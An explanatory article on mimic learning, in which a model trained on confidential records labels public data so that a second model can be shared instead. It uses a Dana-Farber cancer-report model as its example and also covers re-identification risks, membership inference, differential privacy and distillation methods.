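# Mimic learning: sharing a student model instead of sensitive training data

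## What mimic learning is and the problem it addresses

Mimic learning is a way to share what a machine-learning model has learned from confidential records while keeping both the records and that model private. The owner of the records trains a model on them, uses it to label a separate set of non-confidential examples, and trains a second model only on these labeled examples. The owner releases only the second model. Researchers have applied the method to hospital notes, web search and network intrusion detection.

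The Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston is a typical owner of sensitive training data. It holds 37,274 imaging reports from 3,213 patients, which annotators have labelled by hand for details such as whether a cancer had grown or spread. A model trained on those labels can read new reports in bulk. This helps researchers link the genetics of tumours to patients' outcomes, which hospitals mostly record as free text outside clinical trials. Other cancer centres would like such a model too, but privacy restrictions have historically kept these models inside the centres that trained them (Kehl, Jee and colleagues, 2024, *Shareable artificial intelligence to extract cancer outcomes from electronic health records*). Search companies are in a similar position with their query logs. *Share your Model instead of your Data* (Dehghani, Kamps and colleagues, 2017) starts from the complaint that academic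 researchers need these logs to build better ranking systems but mostly cannot get them.

An owner might try a simpler approach, either publishing the records with identifying details removed or publishing the trained model. Both can expose the people in the records.

### Why removing names is often not enough

*Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a hospital record can qualify as de-identified under HIPAA, the American health privacy law. An expert may certify that the risk of identification is very small. More commonly, the hospital removes 18 categories of identifier and must have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify anyone. The European GDPR is stricter because it covers health data for as long as someone can reasonably link them to a person.

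Details that look harmless one at a time can identify a person when combined. Latanya Sweeney picked out the medical records of William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts, using his ZIP code, date of birth and sex. Estimates of the share of Americans whom those three details single out range from 63% to 87%, according to *An Approach to Reducing Information Loss and Achieving Diversity of Sensitive Attributes*. Defenders of de-identification reply that a published dataset is nearly always a sample, so a match may belong to somebody else. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019) tested that argument in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* by estimating the probability that a given match is correct. They put it at 77% for Sweeney's match, and at 99.8% if the records had also listed Weld's five children. They estimate that 15 demographic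 attributes would be enough to correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset, sampled or not.

Free text is harder to de-identify than a table. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) notes that in children's cancer care, a named specialist hospital, a rare diagnosis and a date of service can together identify one child even after every listed identifier has been removed. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, measured the risk on 222,949 notes from a New York hospital. They removed the identifiers with a standard tool and trained a small language model to guess six facts about each patient from the remaining text, including sex, borough and type of insurance. They then found everyone in the patient database who matched the guesses and picked one at random. At best, this identified the right patient 0.34% of the time, about 37 times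 the success rate of always guessing the most common values.

That rate is low, even though the attacker in the experiment could search the complete patient database. But the random pick ignored anything else an attacker might know. The source of the signal is more troubling. Jiang and colleagues scored the guesses at a patient's borough by AUROC, a measure of how well a model separates groups, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The guesses scored 0.83 on the original notes and 0.78 on the de-identified ones. Even the diagnosis alone gave 0.59, and a medical record isn't useful without it.

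Researchers disagree about how safe it is to pseudonymise clinical notes. In *The Text Beside the Image*, Maier (2026) reports tests with fifteen detectors of identifying text and concludes that, with a large enough ensemble of them, pseudonymising the notes "has become very safe". But attacks are getting stronger. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used language models to automatically link pseudonymous writing to real people, which used to take a skilled investigator hours.

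### Why releasing the trained model is also risky

A trained model often retains information about individuals in its training data. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, point out that even models that do well on new data overfit some of their training examples, in effect memorising them. They cite an attack that reconstructed individual faces from a face classifier using only its output probabilities. Anyone who can download a model's weights can run such attacks for as long as they like.

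The attack that matters most for mimic learning is membership inference, in which an attacker tries to determine whether a given record was in a model's training data. Suppose a hospital releases a model trained only on the records of cancer patients, and an insurer has an applicant's old scan report that mentions no tumour. The insurer runs the report through the model and gets unusually confident answers, as tends to happen with reports from the training set. If the insurer correctly infers that the report was in that set, it learns that the applicant has or had cancer, without the model reproducing any text from the patients' notes. Attackers usually automate the comparison by training a second, small model to distinguish outputs on records known to be in the training data from outputs on records known not to be.

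Tonekaboni and colleagues stress that the harm from revealing that a patient's record was in the training data depends on what the attacker already knew. The attacker must already have the record or something close to it. Learning that the patient was in a dataset covering every patient of a general hospital reveals little, but learning that they were in a cohort with a single condition can reveal their diagnosis. De-identifying the training data does not eliminate the risk. Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *De-identification is not enough*, attacked a model trained on de-identified discharge notes and distinguished members of the training set from non-members with an AUROC of 0.79.

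### The mimic-learning answer

Mimic learning puts a second model between the records and the public. It has three steps.

1. The owner trains a *teacher* on the *private data*, meaning the sensitive labelled records, and keeps the teacher private.
2. The teacher labels a set of *public inputs*, which are non-sensitive examples that come without labels.
3. The owner trains a *student* on the public inputs and the teacher's labels, and releases the student.

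At Dana-Farber, the private data were the annotated reports and notes. Kehl and colleagues took their public inputs from another hospital's de-identified documents, which are not fully public because only registered researchers can obtain them. They sent the student model to Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, which tested it on data from its own patients.

The teacher's labels can take several forms. Suppose the teacher classifies a scan report and gives "growing" a probability of 0.70, "stable" 0.25 and "shrinking" 0.05. The *hard label* is the class with the highest probability, "growing". The *soft label* is the full set of three probabilities, so it also shows that "stable" was fairly plausible. The teacher computes these probabilities from raw scores z, called *logits*. The probability of class k is usually exp(z_k) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j.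 For a yes-or-no question, the logit is commonly the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which Dana-Farber's student models learned to reproduce.

Two measures show how well the student has learned. *Accuracy* is the share of inputs on which a model gives the true answer. *Agreement*, which some papers call fidelity, is the share on which the student and teacher give the same answer, right or wrong. A student can match its teacher's accuracy without always agreeing with it. If each is right on 90 of 100 reports, they may give the same ten wrong answers and agree on all 100, or be wrong on different reports and agree on only 80. Accuracy matters to an owner who wants a useful model, while agreement measures how closely the student copies the teacher.

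Mimic learning appeals as a way to protect privacy because the student never trains on a private record, so it cannot memorise the wording of one directly. However, the teacher that produces the student's labels did train on those records, and any information the labels carry about them can reach the student. Papernot and colleagues warn against relying on intuition to judge this risk, because a single record can sometimes change a trained model a great deal. A data owner who wants a guarantee has to limit that influence mathematically.

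### Differential privacy

The standard way to state such a limit is differential privacy. Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it that takes a dataset and releases something: a statistic, a set of labels, a model. Let d and d′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ.

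In words, adding or changing one record can change the probability of any outcome only by a limited amount. ε (epsilon) sets the factor by which that probability can grow, which is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, about 2.7 at ε = 1, and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8. δ (delta) allows a small increase beyond that factor. It has to be much smaller than one divided by the number of records, because a procedure that publishes one randomly chosen record in full meets the definition with ε = 0 and δ equal to that fraction. Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection.

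The definition applies directly to membership inference. Suppose d contains a certain patient's note and d′ does not, and let S be all the outputs that would lead an attacker to conclude that the note was in the training data. The left side of the inequality is then the attacker's chance of correctly identifying a member, and Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] is the chance of mistaking a non-member for a member. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attacker who mistakes 1% of non-members for members can correctly identify at most about 2.7% of members. At ε = 8, the same calculation gives a limit above 100%, which doesn't restrict the attacker, although real attacks may identify far fewer members than the formula permits.

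The strength of a privacy guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If a patient has forty notes, a guarantee for each note is much weaker than a guarantee for the patient. In *Learning Privately from Multiparty Data*, Hamm, Cao and Belkin (2016) protect everything that one contributor supplies, rather than only a single example.

Differential privacy suits mimic learning particularly well because of its post-processing rule. Anything computed from a differentially private output, without going back to the private data, keeps the same guarantee. This is because the result depends only on the output M released, and perhaps on fresh randomness unrelated to the data, and the inequality already covers every set of outputs. So if the teacher's labels are differentially private, a student trained on them is too. The owner can publish the student's weights, and people can query it as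 often as they like with no further loss of privacy.

The rule gives a student no privacy guarantee if its teacher labels data without deliberate randomness, because the teacher has no guarantee to pass on. The rule also stops applying if the owner repeatedly tests versions of the student on the private records and picks the best one, because that choice uses the private data again.

### Where the idea and the name come from

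The training method is older than its use for privacy. In *Model Compression* (2006), Cristian Bucilă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil used a large ensemble of models to label a large dataset, then trained one small network on those labels. The small network was nearly as accurate as the ensemble and took less computation to run. Jimmy Ba and Caruana trained shallow networks to mimic deep ones in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (2014). Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean popularised the term *distillation* in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), and it now covers training one model to reproduce another's outputs for any purpose. Here, mimic learning means distillation used to avoid sharing data.

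Work on student models turned to privacy in 2016, when Hamm and colleagues considered many parties, such as hospitals or owners of smart devices, that each train a classifier on their own data. The classifiers jointly label public inputs, and a trusted party trains one student on those labels and adds noise to it before release. If the labels are hard labels decided by majority vote, one party can flip the label in a near-tie, in the worst case on every input at once, so the privacy guarantee requires heavy noise. If the fraction of votes is used as a soft label instead, one of M parties can change each label by at most 1/M, and the noise needed shrinks by the same factor. Later that year, Papernot and colleagues introduced PATE, in which many teachers vote on each label and noise is added to the votes, so the student no longer has to meet the mathematical restrictions that the earlier proof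 required.

Dehghani and colleagues combined these ideas in 2017 as "privacy preserving mimic learning", which they tested on document ranking. They used "mimic learning" alone for the version without noise. Later authors have been less careful about this distinction. Baza, Salazar and colleagues (2019), in *On Sharing Models Instead of Data using Mimic learning*, proposed the three steps without noise for patient records, and *Mimic Learning to Generate a Shareable Network Intrusion Detection Model* (2019) did the same for network security. Readers therefore cannot tell from the name alone whether a released student comes with a guarantee.

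Mimic learning is easy to confuse with two similarly named things. *Unbox the black-box for the medical explainable AI* describes "interpretable mimic learning", which trains a set of decision trees to imitate a model that is hard to interpret, so that people can see how the model reaches its answers. It is not meant to keep data secret. MIMIC, in capitals, is the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, a collection of de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Dana-Farber's mimic learning experiment took its public inputs from MIMIC.

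## The procedure step by step, with a cancer-records model as the example

Besides the three core steps of mimic learning, the owner has to find suitable public inputs, check how well the student performs, test whether it leaks information and decide who may have it. Kehl and colleagues carried out all of these steps at Dana-Farber, starting with hand-labelled records and ending with two models that other researchers can download.

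### Training and validating the teacher

The owner first splits the private data into a training set for the teacher, a validation set for choosing its settings, and a test set held back for the final comparison. At Dana-Farber, the split was 80%, 10% and 10%. Kehl and colleagues put all of a patient's reports in the same set, because reports on the same patient resemble each other and a teacher trained on some of them would score misleadingly well on the rest.

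They trained two teachers. The first took the imaging reports as input and predicted the answers to ten yes-or-no questions about each: whether there was any cancer, whether it had grown or spread ("progression"), whether it had improved under treatment ("response"), and whether it had reached each of seven parts of the body. The second took 39,191 notes by oncologists, covering 3,588 patients, and predicted the answers to only the first three questions.

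Kehl and colleagues built both teachers by further training public language models on the private records. For the imaging teacher they used BERT, which can process at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so they kept only the first 512 tokens of longer reports. Oncologists' notes are often longer than that, so for these they used Clinical-Longformer, which can process 4,096 tokens. When a note exceeded that limit, they cut the beginning.

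Training adjusts a model to reduce its *loss*, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. For a yes-or-no question the usual loss is binary cross-entropy,

−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)],

where y is 1 if the annotator answered yes and 0 if the annotator answered no, and p is the teacher's probability of yes. When the right answer is yes, a probability of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30, so confident mistakes are by far the most expensive.

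Because the teacher stays with its owner, it can be large and slow. Ba and Caruana, in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, averaged the logits of nine speech-recognition networks to make a better teacher. The nine together had an error rate of 18.5%, compared with 19.5% for the best single network. An owner can also compare different kinds of model. *Mimic Learning to Generate a Shareable Network Intrusion Detection Model* compares four using tenfold cross-validation, which trains a model on nine tenths of the private data, tests it on the remaining tenth, and repeats until every tenth has been the test set once. A random forest, which is a large set of decision trees that vote, did best, with an accuracy of 99.64%.

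Validation also shows whether the teacher has overfitted. A teacher that does much better on its training records than on new ones will label public inputs less accurately and is also likely to reveal more about the records it learned from.

### Collecting and filtering the public inputs

A teacher gives useful labels only to inputs that resemble the ones it learned from. MIMIC covers intensive-care patients with all kinds of illness, so Kehl and colleagues filtered its documents by keyword. They kept an imaging report if it contained "cancer", "restaging" or a word beginning "malignan", and mentioned a relevant type of scan, such as CT or PET. A discharge summary, which a doctor writes at the end of a hospital stay, had to contain "cancer" or "malignan". This left 217,642 imaging reports and 141,377 discharge summaries. The first figure is about seven times the number of documents that the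 teacher for imaging reports had trained on, and the second is about four and a half times the number for the discharge-summary teacher.

That surplus helps the student copy the teacher. Ba and Caruana found that copying works best when the unlabelled inputs far outnumber the teacher's training examples and do not overlap with them, since the teacher is most likely to have overfitted on those examples. But the discharge summaries were only a stand-in for oncologists' notes, and a poor match between public inputs and private data can weaken the student.

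A keyword filter is crude, but it does not use the private data. An owner could instead select the public inputs that most closely resemble the private records, which might produce a better student. The selection would then depend on those records, so an owner who wants a formal privacy guarantee would have to account for that dependence.

### Choosing the form of the labels, and the loss that goes with it

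The teacher now labels every public input. The owner has to decide whether to keep hard labels, soft labels or logits, because each requires a different loss for training the student.

**Hard labels.** If the teacher chooses class c for an input, and the student gives that class a probability of p_c, the loss is

L = −ln p_c.

This is the ordinary loss for training a classifier, with the teacher's answer in place of a human annotator's. Hard labels are easy to store and check, and they are the natural choice when the teacher is a committee that votes or a general language model that replies in words. But they don't record how confident the teacher was, so a scan report gets the label "growing" whether the teacher gives that label a probability of 0.51 or 0.99.

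**Soft labels.** If the teacher's probabilities are q_k and the student's are p_k, the loss is

L = −Σ_k q_k ln p_k.

The loss is lowest when the student reproduces all of the teacher's probabilities. Even the small ones are informative, as Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) explain in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. An image classifier gives a BMW only a small probability of being a garbage truck, but that probability is still many times higher than the one it gives for a carrot. From these differences, the student learns which classes are similar.

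The trouble is that a confident teacher makes these lesser probabilities tiny. In Hinton and colleagues' example, one handwritten 2 has a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, while for another 2 it is the other way around. Numbers that small barely affect the loss. Their remedy is to divide the logits v_k by a *temperature* T before turning them into probabilities:

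q_k = exp(v_k/T) / Σ_j exp(v_j/T).

At T = 1 these are the usual probabilities, and a higher T evens them out. For a report with probabilities of 0.70 for "growing", 0.25 for "stable" and 0.05 for "shrinking", T = 2 gives 0.54, 0.32 and 0.14. The student uses the same temperature during training and returns to T = 1 afterwards.

Raising the temperature T also shrinks the adjustments the student makes in response to the soft labels, in proportion to 1/T². Hinton and colleagues therefore multiply the soft-label loss by T² when they combine it with a second loss on the true labels. In mimic learning, the public inputs usually have no true labels, so there is no second loss to balance and the factor only changes the size of the training steps.

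The best temperature depends on the task and the student. For handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues found that all temperatures above 8 worked about equally well with a large student, but temperatures between 2.5 and 4 were clearly better with a tiny one. For machine translation, Kim and Rush (2016) tried 1, 1.5 and 2 in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* and got the best results with 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

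**Logits.** The student can also learn to reproduce the teacher's raw scores directly. If the student's logits are z_k and the teacher's are v_k, the loss is

L = ½ Σ_k (z_k − v_k)².

Ba and Caruana use an example to argue for training the student on logits instead of probabilities. Logits of 10, 20 and 30 correspond to probabilities of about 0.000000002, 0.00005 and 0.9999. A student that trains on the probabilities will concentrate on the third class and ignore the others, while a student that trains on the logits has to learn all three. Logits of −10, 0 and 10 give exactly the same probabilities, so converting to probabilities also hides the difference between the two cases. In their experiments, students trained on logits performed better than students trained on probabilities.

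Matching logits turns out to be the high-temperature limit of soft labels. With N classes, the slope of the soft-label loss with respect to the student's logit z_i is (p_i − q_i)/T, where both probabilities use temperature T. When T is large, exp(z/T) is close to 1 + z/T. If the logits for each input also average zero, the slope becomes approximately

(z_i − v_i) / (N T²),

which is the slope of the squared-error loss multiplied by a constant. The choice between soft labels and logits is thus partly a choice of how much attention to pay to classes that the teacher considers very unlikely. Hinton and colleagues see a case for paying less. The teacher's own training hardly constrains those scores, so they may be mostly noise, and a small student can waste its capacity on them.

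Kehl and colleagues chose logits, so their loss is the squared difference between the student's log odds and the teacher's. This loss is sensitive to degrees of confidence. If the teacher gives a probability of 99.9% and the student 98%, the squared error is about 9.1. If the teacher gives 60% and the student 50%, it is about 0.16, although the second gap matters more for a yes-or-no decision. Logits suit a model whose users will rank reports or set their own cut-off, as researchers would with Dana-Farber's model. They also give the student the most detailed account of what the teacher computed, and that detail may include traces of the private records.

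### Training a fresh student

The student must not start from the teacher's weights, because they already contain whatever the teacher memorised. Kehl and colleagues started their students from the same public versions of BERT and Clinical-Longformer as the teachers. The students were also the same size as their teachers, whereas distillation for compression usually produces a smaller model.

Training also involves settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. The two approaches used to choose these settings differ in what they expose. *Mimic Learning to Generate a Shareable Network Intrusion Detection Model* describes one of them, which chooses the student by cross-validation on the teacher-labelled public data alone. This choice doesn't use the private data, but it favours students that agree with the teacher on public inputs, and those students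 may not be the most accurate on private ones.

Kehl and colleagues instead tuned their students by hand on Dana-Farber's own validation records. This measures what the owner cares about, but it uses the private data again.

Choosing a student by its performance on sensitive validation records probably leaks little information. An owner who trains 16 students and releases the one that does best on those records reveals at most four bits about them, since four bits are enough to specify one option in 16. But a single bit can be enough to reveal whether a particular person's record was included. The owner can avoid the problem by tuning on a separate labelled set that is not sensitive, if one exists, or by fixing the settings in advance.

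### Students that write text

Dana-Farber's student models output a few numbers for each document. Many organisations would rather share a language model that writes summaries or answers questions, generating text one token at a time. Kehl and colleagues expect a greater privacy risk for such models. Generated text can include details that identify a patient, such as a name or a date, which an answer like "progression" does not.

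One way to train such a student is to have the teacher write the text. Kim and Rush began with the direct extension of soft labels, in which the student matches the teacher's probabilities for every next word of an existing sentence. They wanted the student to match the teacher on whole sentences too. The exact loss would be a sum over every possible sentence, which is far too many to compute, so they replaced it with a single sentence per input:

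1. The teacher writes its most probable output for each input, or a close approximation. Kim and Rush found it by beam search, which extends several promising partial sentences at once and drops the weakest.
2. The student trains on these outputs as if they were correct answers, with the loss −ln p(ŷ | x), where x is the input and ŷ is the teacher's sentence.

Training the student on only the teacher's chosen sentence worked better than matching word by word for translation from English to German, and about as well between Thai and English. It looks like a drastic simplification because the chosen sentence accounted for only 1.3% of the teacher's total probability in translation from German to English. The method is practical for an owner of private data because the teacher can go offline after running once, and staff can search its text for names and other identifiers before any student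 trains on it.

The drawback appears when the student starts writing on its own. During training it always continued a text that the teacher had written. In use it continues its own text, and after an early mistake it is in a situation that it never met in training, so errors can build up. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, address this by letting the student write during training:

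1. The student receives a prompt x and writes a response y.
2. The teacher reads the response and, at each position, gives its own probabilities for the next token.
3. The student adjusts its probabilities towards the teacher's at those positions.
4. The improved student writes new responses, and the cycle repeats.

With a response of n tokens, the loss is the average over prompts and responses of

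(1/n) Σ_i D(p_T(· | x, y_<i) ‖ p_S(· | x, y_<i)).

Here p_T and p_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token i, given the prompt and everything the student has written so far, and D measures how far apart they are. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that the student determines where supervision takes place, while the teacher supplies the targets. If the student writes that a tumour has shrunk when the report describes growth, the teacher's probabilities favour a different word there.

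Agarwal and colleagues used a teacher with about 3 billion parameters and students with between 77 million and 800 million. Averaged over the students, their method's gain over the starting model was 2.1 times that of standard distillation methods in summarising news, 1.7 times in translation and 1.9 times in arithmetic. The method requires a student that can already write adequately, because a student learns little from the teacher's feedback on gibberish. A public language model would normally meet that condition.

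The usual choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P ln(P/Q), and its direction matters when the student is too small to copy the teacher exactly. Suppose the teacher, continuing "the lesion is", gives "stable" a probability of 0.49, "unchanged" 0.49 and "absent" 0.02. One student gives each word a third, and another gives "stable" 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each. The forward divergence, KL(teacher ‖ student), strongly favours the first student, at 0.32 against 1.58, because the second almost never writes a word that the teacher uses half the time. The reverse divergence, KL(student ‖ teacher), slightly favours the second, at 0.63 against 0.68, because the first writes "absent" far too often, which also makes the second clearly preferable for medical reports.

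Agarwal and colleagues found that the better direction depends on the task, and that the reverse direction tends to produce less varied text. Recent methods mostly use the reverse direction, according to *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026). Computing it in full requires the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) describes a common shortcut, which compares only the tokens to which the student assigns the highest probabilities (16 in its experiments).

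On-policy training is less convenient when the teacher holds private information. The teacher has to stay available throughout training and answer new queries that depend on what the student writes, so nobody can review a fixed set of labels beforehand. *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* (Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) also found, in tests on language models, that training on student-written text made membership inference more successful. An owner who values privacy over fluency therefore has reason to prefer teacher-written text.

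### Comparing student and teacher

Once training ends, the owner runs both models on the private test set. Memorial Sloan Kettering also tested Dana-Farber's student models on its own 24,472 imaging reports and 40,701 oncologists' notes. Both hospitals had labelled their records under the same scheme, so the scores are comparable.

The imaging student scored an AUROC above 0.90 on all ten questions at both hospitals, and so did its teacher at Dana-Farber. The notes student and its teacher did the same on their three questions. An AUROC of 0.90 means that the model scores a random report with a finding higher than a random report without it 90% of the time.

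AUROC can make a model look better than it is when the finding is rare, because even a low false-alarm rate across many negative reports can produce more false alarms than true findings. Kehl and colleagues therefore also reported measures based on precision, the share of the model's positive answers that are right, and recall, the share of actual positives that it finds. For progression and response, the imaging student transferred to the second hospital somewhat better on these measures than the notes student did. They suggest this is because imaging reports are more uniform between hospitals, and because MIMIC's imaging reports resemble Dana-Farber's more closely than discharge summaries resemble oncologists' notes.

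The teachers never left Dana-Farber, so we can't tell how much of the notes student's weakness outside Dana-Farber came from distillation and how much its teacher would have shared. The best F1 score, one of the precision-based measures, also overstates how well the model would do in practice, because it uses the cut-off that works best on the test records. A hospital that adopts the model has to set a cut-off before it knows the answers.

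Kehl and colleagues also tried the method on prediction. They trained a third teacher to predict patients' survival from a single imaging report, used it to assign risk scores to the MIMIC reports, and trained a student on those scores. They measured performance with the c-index, the share of pairs of patients whom a model puts in the right order of survival, where guessing scores 0.5. The teacher scored 0.76 at Dana-Farber, and the student scored 0.76 both there and at Memorial Sloan Kettering, so distillation did not reduce performance on this measure. This is perhaps the study's most useful result for mimic learning, because the teacher had learned from patients' later outcomes, which the reports don't contain.

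Before comparing the teacher's and student's scores, an owner should decide how large a gap is acceptable. *Mimic Learning to Generate a Shareable Network Intrusion Detection Model* requires the student's score to be within a set threshold of the teacher's before the student is used. Making this decision once reveals very little about the test records, but reusing the same test set after every adjustment reveals more and makes the final score less trustworthy.

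### Testing for leakage

A good score does not show that the student is safe to release, so the owner can try membership inference on it first.

Kehl and colleagues first deliberately overfitted a teacher model to only 100 oncologist notes. They ran those notes and another 100 it had not trained on through the teacher, then gave a simple attack model the teacher's three scores for each note and the note's true labels. The attack model trained on 60% of the notes and then guessed which of the remaining 80 had been in the teacher's training set. Its AUROC was 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.59 to 0.82). Scores for only three yes-or-no questions can therefore reveal who was in a model's training data.

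They then tried to train a student on the overfit teacher's labels for the MIMIC discharge summaries, and attacked it in the same way. The AUROC fell to 0.55, with an interval from 0.43 to 0.66, which is consistent with guessing. But the student had failed to learn. It ended up giving the same outputs for every note, which could not reveal anything about anyone or help a cancer researcher. The result therefore doesn't prove that distillation removes the leak.

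The experiment therefore gives almost no evidence of how much a working student would leak. An attacker would have the students that Kehl and colleagues released, which had learned from well-trained teachers and gave informative answers. With only 80 notes in the test, the two confidence intervals also overlap, so the drop from 0.71 to 0.55 would be weak evidence even if the student had worked. The result for the teacher is also limited, since a model overfitted to 100 notes probably leaks more than one trained properly on about 31,000.

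A more informative test would run this attack and stronger ones on the student intended for release, using several hundred of the teacher's training notes and as many comparable notes that the teacher never trained on. If the student gives useful answers and the attacks still fail, the owner has some evidence that the student doesn't reveal which notes the teacher trained on, though a better attack might still succeed.

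### Releasing the student

The owner can put a student on the open internet, restrict it to approved users, or keep it on a server and answer queries. Open release is the most useful to others but cannot be undone. Kehl and colleagues chose the second option in October 2024 and published both students through PhysioNet, the archive that also distributes MIMIC. Users must have credentials, complete a training course and sign a data use agreement before they can download the weights.

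The package includes code for running the models and small sets of made-up records for testing them. It also includes warnings that other institutions should validate the models on their own data before any research use, and that nobody should use them in patient care because no regulator has reviewed them. The archive's access controls limit who can mount an attack and give the archive some recourse against misuse, but they do not reduce the information contained in the weights.

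### Whether a general model can replace the private teacher

If a general-purpose language model could label the public documents well enough, there would be no need for a private teacher. Kehl and colleagues tested this with Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta. They had it answer the same questions about a random sample of 20,000 imaging reports and discharge summaries from MIMIC, then trained students on its answers. These students did worse than the ones trained with private teachers. On Dana-Farber's notes, the student's AUROC was 0.86 for progression, 0.83 for response and 0.48, no better than chance, for the presence of any cancer.

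Llama supplied hard labels while the private teachers supplied logits, so the form of the labels may explain part of the difference. To isolate the effect of the smaller sample, Kehl and colleagues also trained versions of their own students on the same 20,000 documents. The score of 0.48 on what should be the easiest question is more likely due to a fault in the labelling or training than to an inability to recognise cancer in a note.

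Later general models do much better on some of these tasks. In *Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models*, Passweg, Schwenke and colleagues (2026) gave 300 German reports from a Basel hospital to five open models that ran on the hospital's own computers, with no further training. The best, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, identified the sites of metastases with 97.6% accuracy, against 98.4% for human readers. It was less reliable on how the cancer had responded to treatment, at 78.3% against 86.0%. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, because whenever two readers agreed, their answer became the reference for scoring everyone. Even so, the models' errors had a pattern that matters for research, since their reports of progression were right at most 77.5% of the time, against 96.6% for the human readers.

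Proprietary models have come close to specialists on longer records. *Fully Automated Abstraction of Longitudinal Breast Oncology Records* (Dickerson, McClure and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the charts of 100 breast cancer patients at Stanford. The median chart was about 3,100 pages long. For 99% of patients, the best model agreed with an oncologist on whether the cancer had returned. It was weaker at reconstructing the exact sequence of treatments. Its overlap with the oncologist's version was 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.86 for a second oncologist.

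Training on private records still has a clear advantage when the answer is not written in the text. Billing codes, for example, follow conventions that a model has to learn from past cases. In *Comparison of proprietary and fine-tuned large language models for multi-label classification*, a group of models trained on a hospital's own radiology reports achieved 70% on F1, a score that combines precision and recall. GPT-5 and two Gemini 2.5 models reached about 58% after seeing some worked examples, and GPT-5 reached only 11% without them. *Investigating fine-tuning versus zero-shot learning for general large language models* reports limited success when Llama models not trained on the patient records predicted five-year survival from the first consultation notes of 59,800 Canadian patients. Training on the records raised one model's AUROC to 0.905, and much smaller models did about as well.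 All these studies used general models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may have narrowed the gaps.

Kehl's group has since moved away from the private teacher for one application. *MatchMiner-AI* (Altreuter, Trukhanov and colleagues, 2024), with Kehl as senior author, describes a system that matches cancer patients to clinical trials. The team trained it entirely on synthetic health records written by a language model and used real records only for evaluation. For patients who had enrolled in trials, 90% of the system's top 20 suggestions were relevant, compared with 17% for a standard text-matching model. Its classifiers, which predict whether a patient and a trial fit, scored AUROCs between 0.94 and 0.98. Anyone can download the weights and the synthetic training records without credentials. The group also published *OncoReasoning-3B*, a small model for the same task that learned from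 gpt-oss-120b.

*Synthetic data distillation enables the extraction of clinical information at scale* recommends an open model even for a general teacher, because OpenAI's terms of service probably forbid releasing a model trained on GPT-4's outputs. Memorial Sloan Kettering used no student and trained an open-source model, Woollie, directly on its patients' records, as Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Large language model trained on clinical oncology data predicts cancer progression*. Woollie scored an AUROC of 0.97 for progression on that hospital's data, but it lacks the separation from private text that a student provides.

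A hospital can often extract facts that a report states outright by running a general model on its own machines, in which case it doesn't need another hospital's student. The case for a private teacher is strongest when the labels record something that general models cannot find in the text, such as how long patients survived or how a particular group of experts judges an ambiguous scan.

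## Why the student can match the teacher, or beat it

In mimic learning, the student usually trains without a single answer that a person has checked. It can still come close to the teacher's accuracy, because its mistakes can arise in only two ways: either the teacher makes the same mistake, or the student departs from the teacher. Counting both gives an upper limit,

err(S) ≤ err(T) + dis(S, T).

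Here err is one minus a model's accuracy, and the disagreement dis(S, T) is one minus the agreement between student and teacher. If a teacher misreads 5% of scan reports and its student disagrees with it on 2%, the student misreads at most 7%. Swapping the two models in the argument shows that the student misreads at least 3%.

Bassily, Thakkar and Thakurta (2018) use the same step in *Model-Agnostic Private Learning via Stability* to bound the error of a student trained on privately produced labels. The step holds for any model and any training method, as long as all three rates refer to the same population of inputs. Close agreement on public inputs therefore guarantees little about private records that look different.

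The two terms on the right require different data. Measuring or reducing the teacher's error takes labelled private records, while disagreement involves no true labels. *Revisiting Model-Agnostic Private Learning* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) defines disagreement as the probability that two classifiers assign different labels to a random unlabelled input. For a student whose task is to reproduce the teacher, the teacher's label on any public input is therefore correct by definition.

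For yes-or-no questions the limit can be sharpened into an equation. When the teacher is wrong and the student disagrees, the student must be right, so

err(S) = err(T) + a − b,

where a is the share of inputs on which the student spoils a right answer, b is the share on which it corrects a wrong one, and a + b is the disagreement. The inequality covers the worst case, b = 0. The student beats the teacher whenever b is larger than a.

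### How many public inputs the student needs

During training, the owner sees only how well the student agrees with the teacher on the m public inputs. Statistical learning theory bounds how much worse that agreement can be on new inputs. The simplest bound assumes that the public inputs are independent random draws and that training picks the student from a list of N possible students.

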